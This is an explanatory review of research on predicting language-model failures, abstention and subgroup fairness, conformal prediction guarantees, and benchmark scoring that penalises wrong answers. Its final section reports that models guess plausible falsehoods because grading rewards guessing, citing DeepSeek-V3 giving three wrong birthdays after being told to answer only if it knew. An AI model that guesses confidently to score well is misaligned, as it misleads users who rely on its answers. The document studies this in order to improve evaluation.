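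PredictaBoard is a benchmark that evaluates models and assessors in pairs, because an assessor alone could score perfectly on a model that always fails. Pacchiardi and colleagues use an accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy on the accepted questions against the share rejected. It shows the same information as a risk-coverage curve, with accuracy in place of risk and rejection in place of coverage. They use it to find the predictably valid region, the largest share of questions the pair can accept while keeping errors within a chosen tolerance.

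For models K and N, with their own confidence scores in place of an assessor, the regions are:

| Error tolerance | Model K | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 80% |
| 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 5% | 30% | 10% |

N is better for a user who tolerates 20% error, and K for a user who needs 10% or less.

The first PredictaBoard experiments paired 41 language models with 12 assessors each, one for every combination of four kinds of embedding and three classifiers. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro and tested them on the rest. In most of the 492 pairs, the assessor did only slightly better than chance, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. No kind of embedding was consistently best. The assessors with high AUROC were all paired with high-accuracy models.

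The best pairs had a large valid region at an error tolerance of 20%, which isn't surprising because the most accurate model was already right 75% of the time. The region was far smaller at 10% and close to zero for every pair at tolerances below 5%. The order of the best pairs also changed with the tolerance.

An AUROC of 0.7 isn't enough for strict limits. To see why, suppose a model is 75% accurate and the assessor's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves with the same spread.

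| AUROC | Region at 20% error | At 10% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 82% | 24% | 3% |
| 0.85 | 92% | 67% | 42% |

At a tolerance of 5%, the better assessor lets the same model answer about 14 times as many questions.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked at the assessor's worst mistakes in the best model-assessor pair at 20% error. The model in that pair was a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The questions that the assessor wrongly predicted GPT-4o would answer correctly were short, and many looked straightforward. Those it wrongly predicted GPT-4o would fail were very long, and many were about law or engineering. The researchers attribute the mismatches to GPT-4o, because the assessor's estimates seemed reasonable. But the pattern could equally come from an assessor that relies on crude cues such as length, and ten examples are too few to tell which explanation is right.

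When the researchers used the same assessors on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks not used in training, the valid regions were smaller. The best pairs were also different, so a company can't assume that the best assessor on one benchmark will be the best on another.

### Rating the demands of each question

Embeddings capture what a question is about but may miss what makes it hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates what each question demands. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

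They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two are for how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Ten simple additions rate higher than one for the amount of work, but not for mathematical reasoning. A 19th number is for how hard the answer is to guess, since a multiple-choice question is easier to get right by luck.

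A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the scales, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ratings. They then tested 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate a model's success rate at level 3 of logical reasoning, for example, the researchers used only questions whose other demands were no higher than 3, so that failures were less likely to be due to a lack of knowledge.

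A model's abilities together form its profile. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low. A profile can thus predict a failure and suggest a reason for it. In the 15 profiles, knowledge depended mainly on model size, while models that reason step by step scored higher on logic and mathematics.

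For the formal predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate assessor for each language model. Each assessor was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and used only the question's 19 numbers as inputs. They compared it with a random forest that used word embeddings and with a fine-tuned LLaMA model that read the whole question. They tested all three on familiar data, on entire tasks withheld from training, and on entire benchmarks withheld from training. Each cell gives AUROC, followed by calibration error in brackets. The averages give more weight to more accurate language models.

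| Assessor | Familiar data | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.747 (0.037) |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |

On familiar data, the demand ratings ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned assessor did. On unfamiliar data they ranked them better, and their calibration was better on both. Training on the ratings took four seconds on a laptop processor for each language model, not counting the time needed to rate the questions, while training the fine-tuned assessor took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

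The difference between 0.84 here and 0.7 in PredictaBoard doesn't show that demand ratings are that much better, because the General Scales questions come from many benchmarks of varying difficulty. Suppose a model gets 90% right on one benchmark and 50% on another of the same size. An assessor that could identify only a question's benchmark would have an AUROC of 0.74, even though it couldn't tell easy questions from hard ones within either benchmark. The comparison between the three assessors is fairer, because all three were tested on the same questions.

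### Does an assessor inherit the blind spots of its training data?

An assessor learns only from the failures in its training set, so it may be confidently wrong about other kinds of failure. The General Scales results support this. When an assessor used word embeddings to predict GPT-4o's performance, its AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar data to 0.40 on new benchmarks. On the new benchmarks it tended to rate GPT-4o's wrong answers above its right ones, so choosing at random which questions to accept would have worked better than using the assessor.

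Demand ratings reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Their AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Both models date from 2024, so the experiment doesn't show how predictable current models are.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to limited training data. Many combinations of demands don't appear in their 63 tasks, and few questions were hard enough to make the best models fail. They expect an assessor trained on a fuller range of demands to do as well on new benchmarks as on familiar ones. They haven't tested this, but it is plausible because the ratings place unfamiliar questions on the same scales as familiar ones.

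More questions won't improve the predictions if the inputs leave out whatever causes the failures. None of the 18 scales measures the language of a question or the kind of user who asks it. If a model fails more often in Swahili and the Swahili questions have the same ratings as the English ones, the assessor will give both the same chance of success. Adding a scale for language would fix this, but someone would first have to notice the problem. Wrong answer keys cause a similar error, because the assessor learns to predict the recorded mark rather than whether the answer was correct.

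An assessor trained to predict a model's failures has fewer failures to learn from as the model improves. A model with 98% accuracy fails only about 20 of 1,000 questions. An assessor trained on an old model's results would also miss some of the new model's failures, because each upgrade that Xu and Wu tested made performance reliably worse on some questions.

An assessor that sees only the question cannot predict some failures. Model F has an 80% chance of answering correctly on every item, so no amount of training data could raise an assessor's AUROC above 0.5. Checking whether repeated answers agree would catch many of F's errors but miss the errors that E repeats every time. An assessor might catch those if they follow a pattern in the questions, so the two methods can complement each other.

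Testing an assessor on a random sample of held-out questions will miss most of these problems, because the sample contains the same kinds of questions as the training set. Withholding a whole benchmark, as Zhou and colleagues did, is a harder and more realistic test. A company can do the same with its own records by training the assessor on all but one product or language, setting the threshold, and checking the error rate on the one it left out.

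## Does abstaining make a model reliable for every subgroup?

A model can become more accurate overall by abstaining when it is uncertain, without becoming more accurate for one of the subgroups. Suppose a model answers 100 questions from each of two groups, and a developer keeps only the answers whose confidence score passes a threshold.

| | Accuracy on all questions | Confident answers | Accuracy of confident answers | Coverage |
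|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90% | 80 right, 1 wrong | 98.8% | 81% |
| Group 2 | 50% | 20 right, 20 wrong | 50% | 40% |
| Both | 70% | 100 right, 21 wrong | 82.6% | 60.5% |

Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 83%. Accuracy for group 2 stays at 50%, because the model's confident answers for that group are wrong as often as its other answers. The gap between the groups grows from 40 to 49 percentage points, and the model answers 81% of group 1's questions but only 40% of group 2's. Group 2 therefore accounts for half of the questions but only a third of the answers that the developer keeps, and this change in the mix produces more than half of the overall gain.

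### Five datasets where the gap grew

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) looked for this pattern in five datasets, each with a misleading feature that a model can learn to rely on.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is this celebrity's hair blond? | Gender |
| Waterbirds | Is this a waterbird or a land bird? | Water or land in the background |
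| CheXpert-device | Does this X-ray show fluid around the lungs? | A support device, such as a chest drain |
| CivilComments | Is this online comment toxic? | A mention of Christianity |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | Negation words |

They formed one group for each combination of label and feature, such as waterbirds on land. They then trained a standard model on each dataset, used its highest class probability as the confidence score, and measured each group's accuracy as coverage fell.

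Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but the worst group (the one with the lowest accuracy when the model answers everything) gained less or lost accuracy. On MultiNLI, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the second-worst group's from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. Blond men, who tend to be the worst group there, make up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples. On the other three datasets, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. In the X-ray data, the worst group tends to be patients with fluid around the lungs but no support device.

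To check whether abstention affected the groups unequally, Jones and colleagues compared the model with a "group-agnostic reference", which keeps the same total number of right and wrong answers but picks them at random without regard to group. In the worked example, the model keeps 100 of its 140 right answers (71%) and 21 of its 60 wrong ones (35%). Applying those rates to both groups gives group 2 an accuracy of 67%, rather than its actual 50%, and group 1 an accuracy of 95%. On the real datasets, the worst group also did substantially worse than under the reference.

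### The distribution of margins

Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with a quantity called the margin. The margin of an answer is its confidence if the answer is right, and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. A threshold τ removes the answers with margins between −τ and τ, which leaves:

selective accuracy = P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)]

Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the groups differ only in their average margin.

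| Average margin | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy at τ = 1 | Coverage at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Raising the threshold removes the middle of the curve and leaves the two tails. Accuracy rises in the first two groups because their tail of right answers is larger, and falls in the third because its tail of wrong answers is larger.

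Jones and colleagues proved a general version of this for symmetric distributions that meet a mild condition on their shape, which the bell curve satisfies. Under these conditions, accuracy that starts at 50% or more rises steadily with the threshold, and accuracy that starts lower falls steadily. The result fits CelebA, where the worst group started below 50%. It doesn't cover Waterbirds or CheXpert-device. In both, the worst group started above 50%, but its margins were skewed towards confident errors, and accuracy first rose and then fell.

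Even when every group gains, the weaker one usually gains less than it would under the group-agnostic reference, which abstains even-handedly. If the first two rows of the table describe groups of equal size, the reference would bring the weaker group to 77% at this threshold, not 68%. Jones and colleagues proved that the weaker group falls short at every threshold when two groups have bell-shaped margin distributions that differ only in their average. To match or beat the reference at every threshold, the weaker group needs an unusually large concentration of barely confident answers. If its error rate is four times that of the other groups, the density of its margins around zero must be at least four times as high.

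### Equal accuracy first

If unequal accuracy across groups causes the problem, removing it before setting a threshold should help. Jones and colleagues tested this with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains a model to minimise the loss, a measure of error, in the group where it is highest. Standard training minimises the average loss. Group DRO made accuracy much more similar across groups. When these models abstained, the worst group's accuracy improved on all five datasets at about the rate of the group-agnostic reference, with small gaps remaining on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

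Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but not for new inputs. Developers can't use this method if they lack those labels or have bought a finished model.

Such a developer can still change the confidence score. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, compared scores for three vision-language models that classify a picture by matching it with descriptions such as "a photo of a waterbird". One score was the lead of the best-matching label over the second-best. Another was the raw match score of the best label. Both scores leave the model's answers unchanged. The researchers set each threshold to give about 80% coverage and measured how far the least-answered group fell below the overall figure. These are the results for Waterbirds:

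| | Shortfall using the lead | Shortfall using the raw match | Change in overall error from switching to the raw match |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 13.3 points | 4.2 points | +2.3 points |
| LAION CLIP | 22.0 | 4.0 | +1.9 |
| SigLIP | 15.6 | 6.2 | +1.5 |

The raw match spread the abstentions much more evenly, with a modest increase in error. On NICO++, which pictures 60 kinds of object in six contexts, switching to the raw match changed the shortfall by between −4.3 and +0.3 points and raised the error rate in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Neither score was better on both datasets.

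Mixing random numbers into the confidence score evens out coverage, because a random score has no relation to group membership, but it also makes the score worse at finding errors. Sahoo and colleagues used random mixing as a minimum standard for any remedy. On Waterbirds, the raw match met that standard, with an error rate 2.1 to 3.3 points lower than random mixing would give for the same shortfall. On NICO++, it did no better than random mixing for OpenAI's model and about the same for the other two.

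They also give a formula that predicts which groups will go short. Let A be the chance that a random member of a group has a higher confidence score than a random person or item outside it, and let π be the group's share of all inputs. Then:

average shortfall in coverage = (1 − π) × (½ − A)

The average is over all possible levels of overall coverage. For a group with a quarter of the inputs and an A of 0.3, the average is 0.75 × 0.2, or 15 points. A developer needs group labels for this check, but doesn't need to know which answers were right.

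### Voters' names and translated questions

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, and few studies have tested language models so far. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) examines models that guess voters' ethnicity from their names and may decline to guess. Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, labelled 50.5% of all voters in one sample but 25.0% of Black voters. If Black voters were a fifth of an electorate, they would be about a tenth of the people such a model labelled, and a researcher who studied only the labelled voters would underestimate their share by about half.

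Haiku was 89.3% accurate on the voters it labelled. But pyethnicity, a specialised tool, reached 94.1% when the researchers kept only its most confident labels, matching the number of voters Haiku had labelled. They conclude that the language models' high accuracy is largely a result of abstaining. Pyethnicity's confidence was also uneven, since its most confident half contained only 29.4% of Black voters.

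*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) applies a fixed threshold to the same items in different languages. Coverage differed between languages, and translating the inputs reduced the gaps. The paper also cites Feng and colleagues (2024), who found that abstention strategies developed on English lose accuracy in low-resource languages.

### Is it wrong to decline one group more often?

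In the worked case, the model declines to answer 60% of group 2's questions, compared with 19% of group 1's. Jones and colleagues measured only accuracy and left the fairness of unequal coverage to later research. How much this gap in coverage harms group 2 depends on what happens to the declined questions.

| | Right answers if the model answers everything | If nobody answers the declined questions | If a person answers them with a 10% error rate |
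|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90 | 80 | 97 |
| Group 2 | 50 | 20 | 74 |

If nobody answers the declined questions, group 2 loses 30 right answers through abstention and group 1 loses 10. A long wait for a person would be a milder form of the same harm. If a competent person is available to answer them, group 2 gains 24 right answers and group 1 gains 7. Deferring the harder cases then helps group 2 more, even though the model declines that group's questions more often.

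Forcing equal coverage would undo much of this. If the developer lowered group 2's threshold until the model answered 81% of that group's questions too, the model would answer 41 questions that would otherwise go to the person. It would get about half of them right, while the person gets 90% right, so group 2 would lose about 16 right answers.

Abstention can also make some kinds of fairness possible. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 proof by Schreuder and Chzhen that a classifier forced to decide every case can't always satisfy certain fairness criteria. One is equalised odds, which requires the rates of correct detections and false alarms to each be the same across groups. The 2026 paper proposes abstaining only where the data give enough evidence to reject both possible answers for a subgroup, so that a subgroup doesn't lose answers just because it is small.

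Deferring more of one group's questions is justified only if those questions are harder for the model. An evaluator can test this by checking how often the declined answers would have been right. In the worked case, 10 of 19 (53%) would have been right for group 1 and 30 of 60 (50%) for group 2, so the threshold rejects answers of similar quality from both. If 90% of group 2's declined answers had been right, the system would be withholding good answers from that group. Sahoo and colleagues found one way this could happen. Placing the same birds in front of different backgrounds changed the model's confidence score, so whether it answered depended partly on the background.

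### How a developer certifies a threshold

To promise a limit on the error rate for new questions, a developer has to allow for chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method for image classifiers does this, and Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, apply it to software that identifies molecules from laboratory measurements. It works roughly like this:

1. Choose a target error rate and an acceptable chance of breaking it, such as 5%.
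2. Take labelled questions that played no part in training. For each candidate threshold, count the accepted answers, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Find the error rate p at which k or fewer errors in n answers would occur only 5% of the time. This is the upper limit that the data can certify.
4. Among the thresholds whose upper limit is within the target, use the one with the highest coverage.

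If there are no errors, the limit has a simple formula:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Accepted answers | Errors | Error rate certified at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | below about 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | below 1% |
| 300 | 3 | below about 2.6% |

These limits apply to a single threshold chosen in advance. When a developer tries many thresholds on the same questions, the method applies a Bonferroni correction. With 100 thresholds, each test must use a 0.05% significance level, so a developer who sees 300 answers without an error can certify only that the error rate is below 2.5%. The developer can avoid most of this loss by choosing the threshold on one set of questions and certifying it on another.

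The certificate applies to the average over all accepted answers, provided new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones. In the worked case, 21 of the 121 accepted answers are wrong, which is enough to certify an overall error rate below about 24%. The certificate is valid even though half of group 2's accepted answers are wrong.

### A certificate for each subgroup

The obvious remedy is to certify a separate threshold for each subgroup. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of this approach in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They gave three small language models multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge and set a 10% limit on the error rate. They sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard, and used a Bonferroni correction to divide the allowed 5% chance of failure among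 the groups. A question that failed its group's threshold could still pass a threshold for the whole set, which they certified on the questions left over from the groups.

| | Coverage with one threshold | Coverage with group thresholds | Error rate with group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 2.5% |

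The group thresholds reduced coverage by 21 to 37 points. Much of that loss was unnecessary, because the thresholds pushed the error rate far below the 10% that the researchers were willing to accept.

When Salem and colleagues repeated the experiment on 500 random splits of the questions, the single threshold's measured error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 9% to 11% of them, about twice the intended share. They attribute this to the small number of calibration questions. It probably also happened because their procedure tries 100 thresholds without correcting for the search, and because the error rate measured on the test half varies by chance. When they changed the mix of easy and hard questions between calibration and testing, the single threshold broke the limit in up to 47% of trials.

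The experiment's difficulty groups come from the model's own confidence scores, so it shows what a developer gives up to certify each group, but not whether the certificates protect groups of people. Those groups often have too few labelled cases to certify. Certifying an error rate below 10% takes at least 29 accepted answers, all of them correct. Certifying 20 subgroups at once takes at least 57 in each. If the model answers only 40% of a subgroup's questions, as it does for group 2, the developer needs about 143 labelled questions from that subgroup to get 57 accepted answers.

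A model can also satisfy a group certificate without being useful to the group, as Group 2 shows. Half of the model's confident answers for this group are wrong, so unless a stricter threshold separates the wrong answers from the right ones, the model can keep the group's error rate below 10% only by answering none of its questions. Salem and colleagues saw this on MMLU-Pro, a harder test, where Qwen3-4B abstained on every question. A certificate for a subgroup therefore means little unless the developer also publishes the subgroup's coverage.

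### Conformal prediction

A model that is unsure between two diagnoses can name both instead of abstaining. Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. For a 90% promise, a hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 past patients whose diagnoses are known and whom the developer did not use in training.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the truth surprised the model.
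3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

If the new patient comes from the same population, the score of their true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true diagnosis is on the list. With n past patients and a permitted failure rate α, the hospital takes the score in place k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up:

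set coverage ≥ k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Set coverage is how often the set contains the true answer. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's quality, but a poor model produces larger sets, and a useless one may include every diagnosis. For numerical forecasts, the set is a range around the prediction.

The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over the whole population. If set coverage is 92% for nine-tenths of patients and 72% for the other tenth, the average is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%, so the hospital still meets a 90% guarantee.

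The same averaging hides errors when a list with one diagnosis is treated as an answer and a longer list as an abstention. Suppose half the patients get a single diagnosis, which is right 84% of the time, and the other half get longer lists that contain the truth 96% of the time. Set coverage is 90%, but 16% of the answers are wrong.

### No guarantee for every individual

Patients would prefer a guarantee that holds for people exactly like them. Without further assumptions, no method can provide that guarantee for every possible input and still give useful prediction sets. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to Vovk (2012) and to Barber and colleagues (2021).

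When a hospital records age, weight and blood tests precisely, no past patient matches a new one on every measurement. The data therefore can't rule out that patients with exactly these values have different outcomes from similar patients. A method that must be reliable however outcomes relate to the measurements has to allow for this possibility, and it can do so only with prediction sets too large to be useful. Assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes allows smaller sets, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

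Guarantees are possible for groups named in advance. The simplest method, Mondrian conformal prediction, applies the steps above to each group separately, so a group whose diagnoses are harder to predict gets a looser cut-off and longer lists. The hospital must know each new patient's group and have enough past patients from it. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine past patients per group, and a 95% guarantee requires at least 19. With fewer, there is no score to use as the cut-off, and the formally correct response is to list every possible diagnosis.

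### Forecasts for Alzheimer's patients

Zhong, Wang and their co-authors audited these guarantees in forecasts of how Alzheimer's disease will develop. They used two groups of volunteers, of 400 and 658 people, and two models that use data from one visit to predict brain-scan, laboratory and cognitive measurements one, two and four years later. Before looking at the results, they chose one subgroup to check for each of nine attributes, such as age or symptom severity, usually the subgroup at highest risk. They counted a band as failing if its set coverage was more than one percentage point below the target of 90% or 95%.

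They report failures in 57 of 68 combinations of subgroup, model and target. The abstract attributes all 57 to bands calibrated on the whole population, but the detailed results don't support this. Those bands failed in 44% of the subgroups, and separate bands for each subgroup failed in 71%. The 57 apparently include every combination in which at least one of the two standard methods failed.

These are some of the results for one forecasting model in the smaller group of volunteers, with a target of 90%:

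| Subgroup | Test visits | One band for everybody | Separate bands | Repaired bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 277 | 90.6% | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 85.4% | 89.3% | 93.2% |
| Two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises risk | 45 | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% |
| More severe dementia | 40 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% |

Many of the subgroups are so small that some failures must be due to chance. In a subgroup of 40 visits, a band with a true set coverage of exactly 90% would still count as failing about 37% of the time. Averages across subgroups are better evidence. With one band for everybody, set coverage in the subgroups defined by genetic risk or severity was on average 6.1 points below target (95% interval 3.3 to 8.9). In those defined by age, sex, education or race, the average shortfall was zero, although some, such as the oldest patients, fell short.

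Zhong and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. First, forecasts for severely ill patients have more large errors, so a band wide enough for the population is too narrow for them. Collecting more data doesn't change this, but a separate, wider band does. Second, a separate band needs enough patients to calibrate it. When a subgroup was too small for the proper calculation, the researchers used the largest error they had seen. With n past cases, this fixes coverage at only n/(n + 1), which is 80% for four cases. Separate bands therefore help severely ill patients but are unreliable for small subgroups, which is why they did so badly for people with two copies of APOE4.

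The repair gives each subgroup its own band, which can't be narrower than the band for the whole population. The researchers calibrate each subgroup's band by reusing forecasts from their other rounds of testing, which raises the typical number of visits per subgroup and forecast date from about 17 to 78. The repaired bands met the target in 91% of the subgroups, and their median width was only slightly greater than that of the standard population band. For patients with more severe dementia, however, the 90% band was about twice as wide, so a doctor would learn much less from it.

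Reusing data also lowers the formal guarantee to a set coverage of only about 80% for a 90% target, although the measured results were mostly close to the target. The repair didn't fully work for the rarest combinations. Among APOE4 carriers with more severe dementia, a single band for everyone had a set coverage of 64% against a 90% target. With a 95% target, even the repaired band reached only about 91%.

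### Groups that nobody has named

The Alzheimer's audit could check only the subgroups on its list. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't need a list. It learns a small number of typical patterns of error and describes each patient as a mixture of them, such as 70% of one pattern and 30% of another. It then converts each conformal score into a percentile for patients with that mixture. A score of 0.6 might be ordinary for a mixture whose cases are usually hard and extreme for one whose cases are usually easy. Finally, it applies the standard method to the percentiles, with one cut-off for everybody.

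The researchers compared it with the standard method and with one that protects every combination of the named attributes. The table shows how far the groups' set coverage was from the 90% target on average, with the average number of answers per set in brackets.

| | Standard method | Every named combination | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records (MIMIC-IV) | 27.1 points (1.2) | 19.7 (2.8) | 0.8 (1.1) |
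| Nursery-school applications | 20.4 (2.2) | 15.5 (2.9) | 11.8 (1.1) |
| Breast-tissue images | 15.7 (2.9) | 11.6 (3.9) | 6.2 (2.2) |

Protecting every combination made the sets much larger. The tissue images have only four possible diagnoses, so sets averaging 3.9 of them are almost useless to a doctor. This approach also missed the target partly because it was too cautious, with overall coverage above 96% on all three datasets. The new method brought the groups' coverage closer to the target with smaller sets, but on the nursery-school data the groups were still almost 12 percentage points away on average.

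The standard method did suspiciously badly in these tests. Its set coverage should average at least 90%, but over 20 runs it averaged 84% on the nursery-school data, and on the hospital records its coverage had a standard deviation of more than 10 points between runs. Either the data violated the method's assumptions or the comparison was flawed, so the improvement from 27.1 to 0.8 may be exaggerated. On the hospital records, FaReG, another recent method that searches for groups, did slightly better than the new one, with an average distance of 0.5 points.

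The new method's formal guarantee is still marginal. For any particular group G, the researchers prove only that:

set coverage in G ≥ 1 − α − Δ

Here Δ is the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of percentiles in the group and in the whole population. If Δ is 0.05, a 90% guarantee becomes an 85% guarantee for that group. The method is designed to make Δ small but can't ensure that it is, and measuring Δ requires knowing who belongs to the group and their true diagnoses. A hospital can use the method without naming any groups, but it still has to collect labelled cases from patients with a rare disease to find out whether the method works for them.

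## How should a benchmark score "I don't know"?

A hospital may want a model that abstains on doubtful cases, but most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. Under right-or-wrong grading, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If q is the chance that the model's best guess is right, guessing earns q points on average, so it scores higher than abstaining whenever q is above zero.

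Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 four-option questions and has no information about the other 40. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60%. If it guesses at random, it will get about 10 of them right and score about 70%, but it will also give about 30 wrong answers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best policy under this grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. They argue that this helps explain why language models still hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The proof is about how to score well on a test, so it doesn't establish how much of a model's guessing comes from such tests. But the model that Luo and colleagues rewarded only for right answers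 was overconfident, which supports a link between this grading and guessing.

Kalai and colleagues also checked how ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards graded abstention in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for it, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a 10-point scale. "I don't know" might get only 3 or 4 points there for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors might get 5 or 6. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would get a perfect result on that measure. The survey covers only prominent benchmarks, and some less prominent ones accept "I don't know" as a right answer.

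### Stating a confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping existing benchmarks and adding a scoring rule to the prompt. The rule tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Then:

expected score for answering = q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is greater than t, so answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds the target.

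| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if q = 60% | If q = 80% | If q = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

(The paper prints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

This is Chow's rejection rule with the loss for a rejection, d, set to 1 − t. The proposal also requires telling the model the target, just as students in some school exams are told that wrong answers lose marks. If evaluators kept the penalty secret, cautious models would have an advantage over bold ones when it was large and a disadvantage when it was small. A model given the target can adjust how readily it answers to suit the penalty.

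### Why one target isn't enough

A model that follows a target gives only the answers whose chance of being right exceeds t. Those answers correspond to one point on its risk-coverage curve. If coverage is c and selective risk is r, the average score per question is:

score = c × (1 − r/(1 − t))

Model K, from the earlier example, gets its 4th, 8th and 10th most confident answers wrong. Its total score on the ten questions depends on the target and on how many answers it gives:

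| Target | Penalty | 3 answers | 7 answers | 9 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 3 | 5.75 | **6.5** | 6.25 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 3 | **4.5** | 4 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | **3** | −3 | −11 | −20 |

As with Chow's costs, the number of answers that scores best (in bold) depends on the target. A benchmark that used only the 0.6 target wouldn't show whether K can be more selective when errors are penalized more heavily. Repeating the questions at several targets traces more of the curve.

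Unlike the curve, this test also depends on calibration, so a low score can come from poor ranking, poor calibration or failure to follow the instruction.

Averaging over every target leads to a familiar formula. Suppose the evaluator multiplies each score by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. If the model answers whenever its confidence s is above the target, its average score on a question over all targets from 0 to 1 is:

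½ × [y − (y − s)²]

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that this expression is half the reward in an existing method for training models to report their confidence. Testing at every target is therefore equivalent to scoring with the reward for right answers and calibration in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

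### AA-Omniscience

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 short factual questions, which cover 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions using authoritative sources. The models being tested can't search the web, and the prompt tells them that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

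index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers)/all questions

Abstentions and partly right answers, such as a figure with too little detail, score zero. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5, although the prompt doesn't include a number.

At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus, with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A model that declined every question would have come fourth. Artificial Analysis concluded in its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. This holds for these questions, which the developers made difficult for leading models, but not for questions in general.

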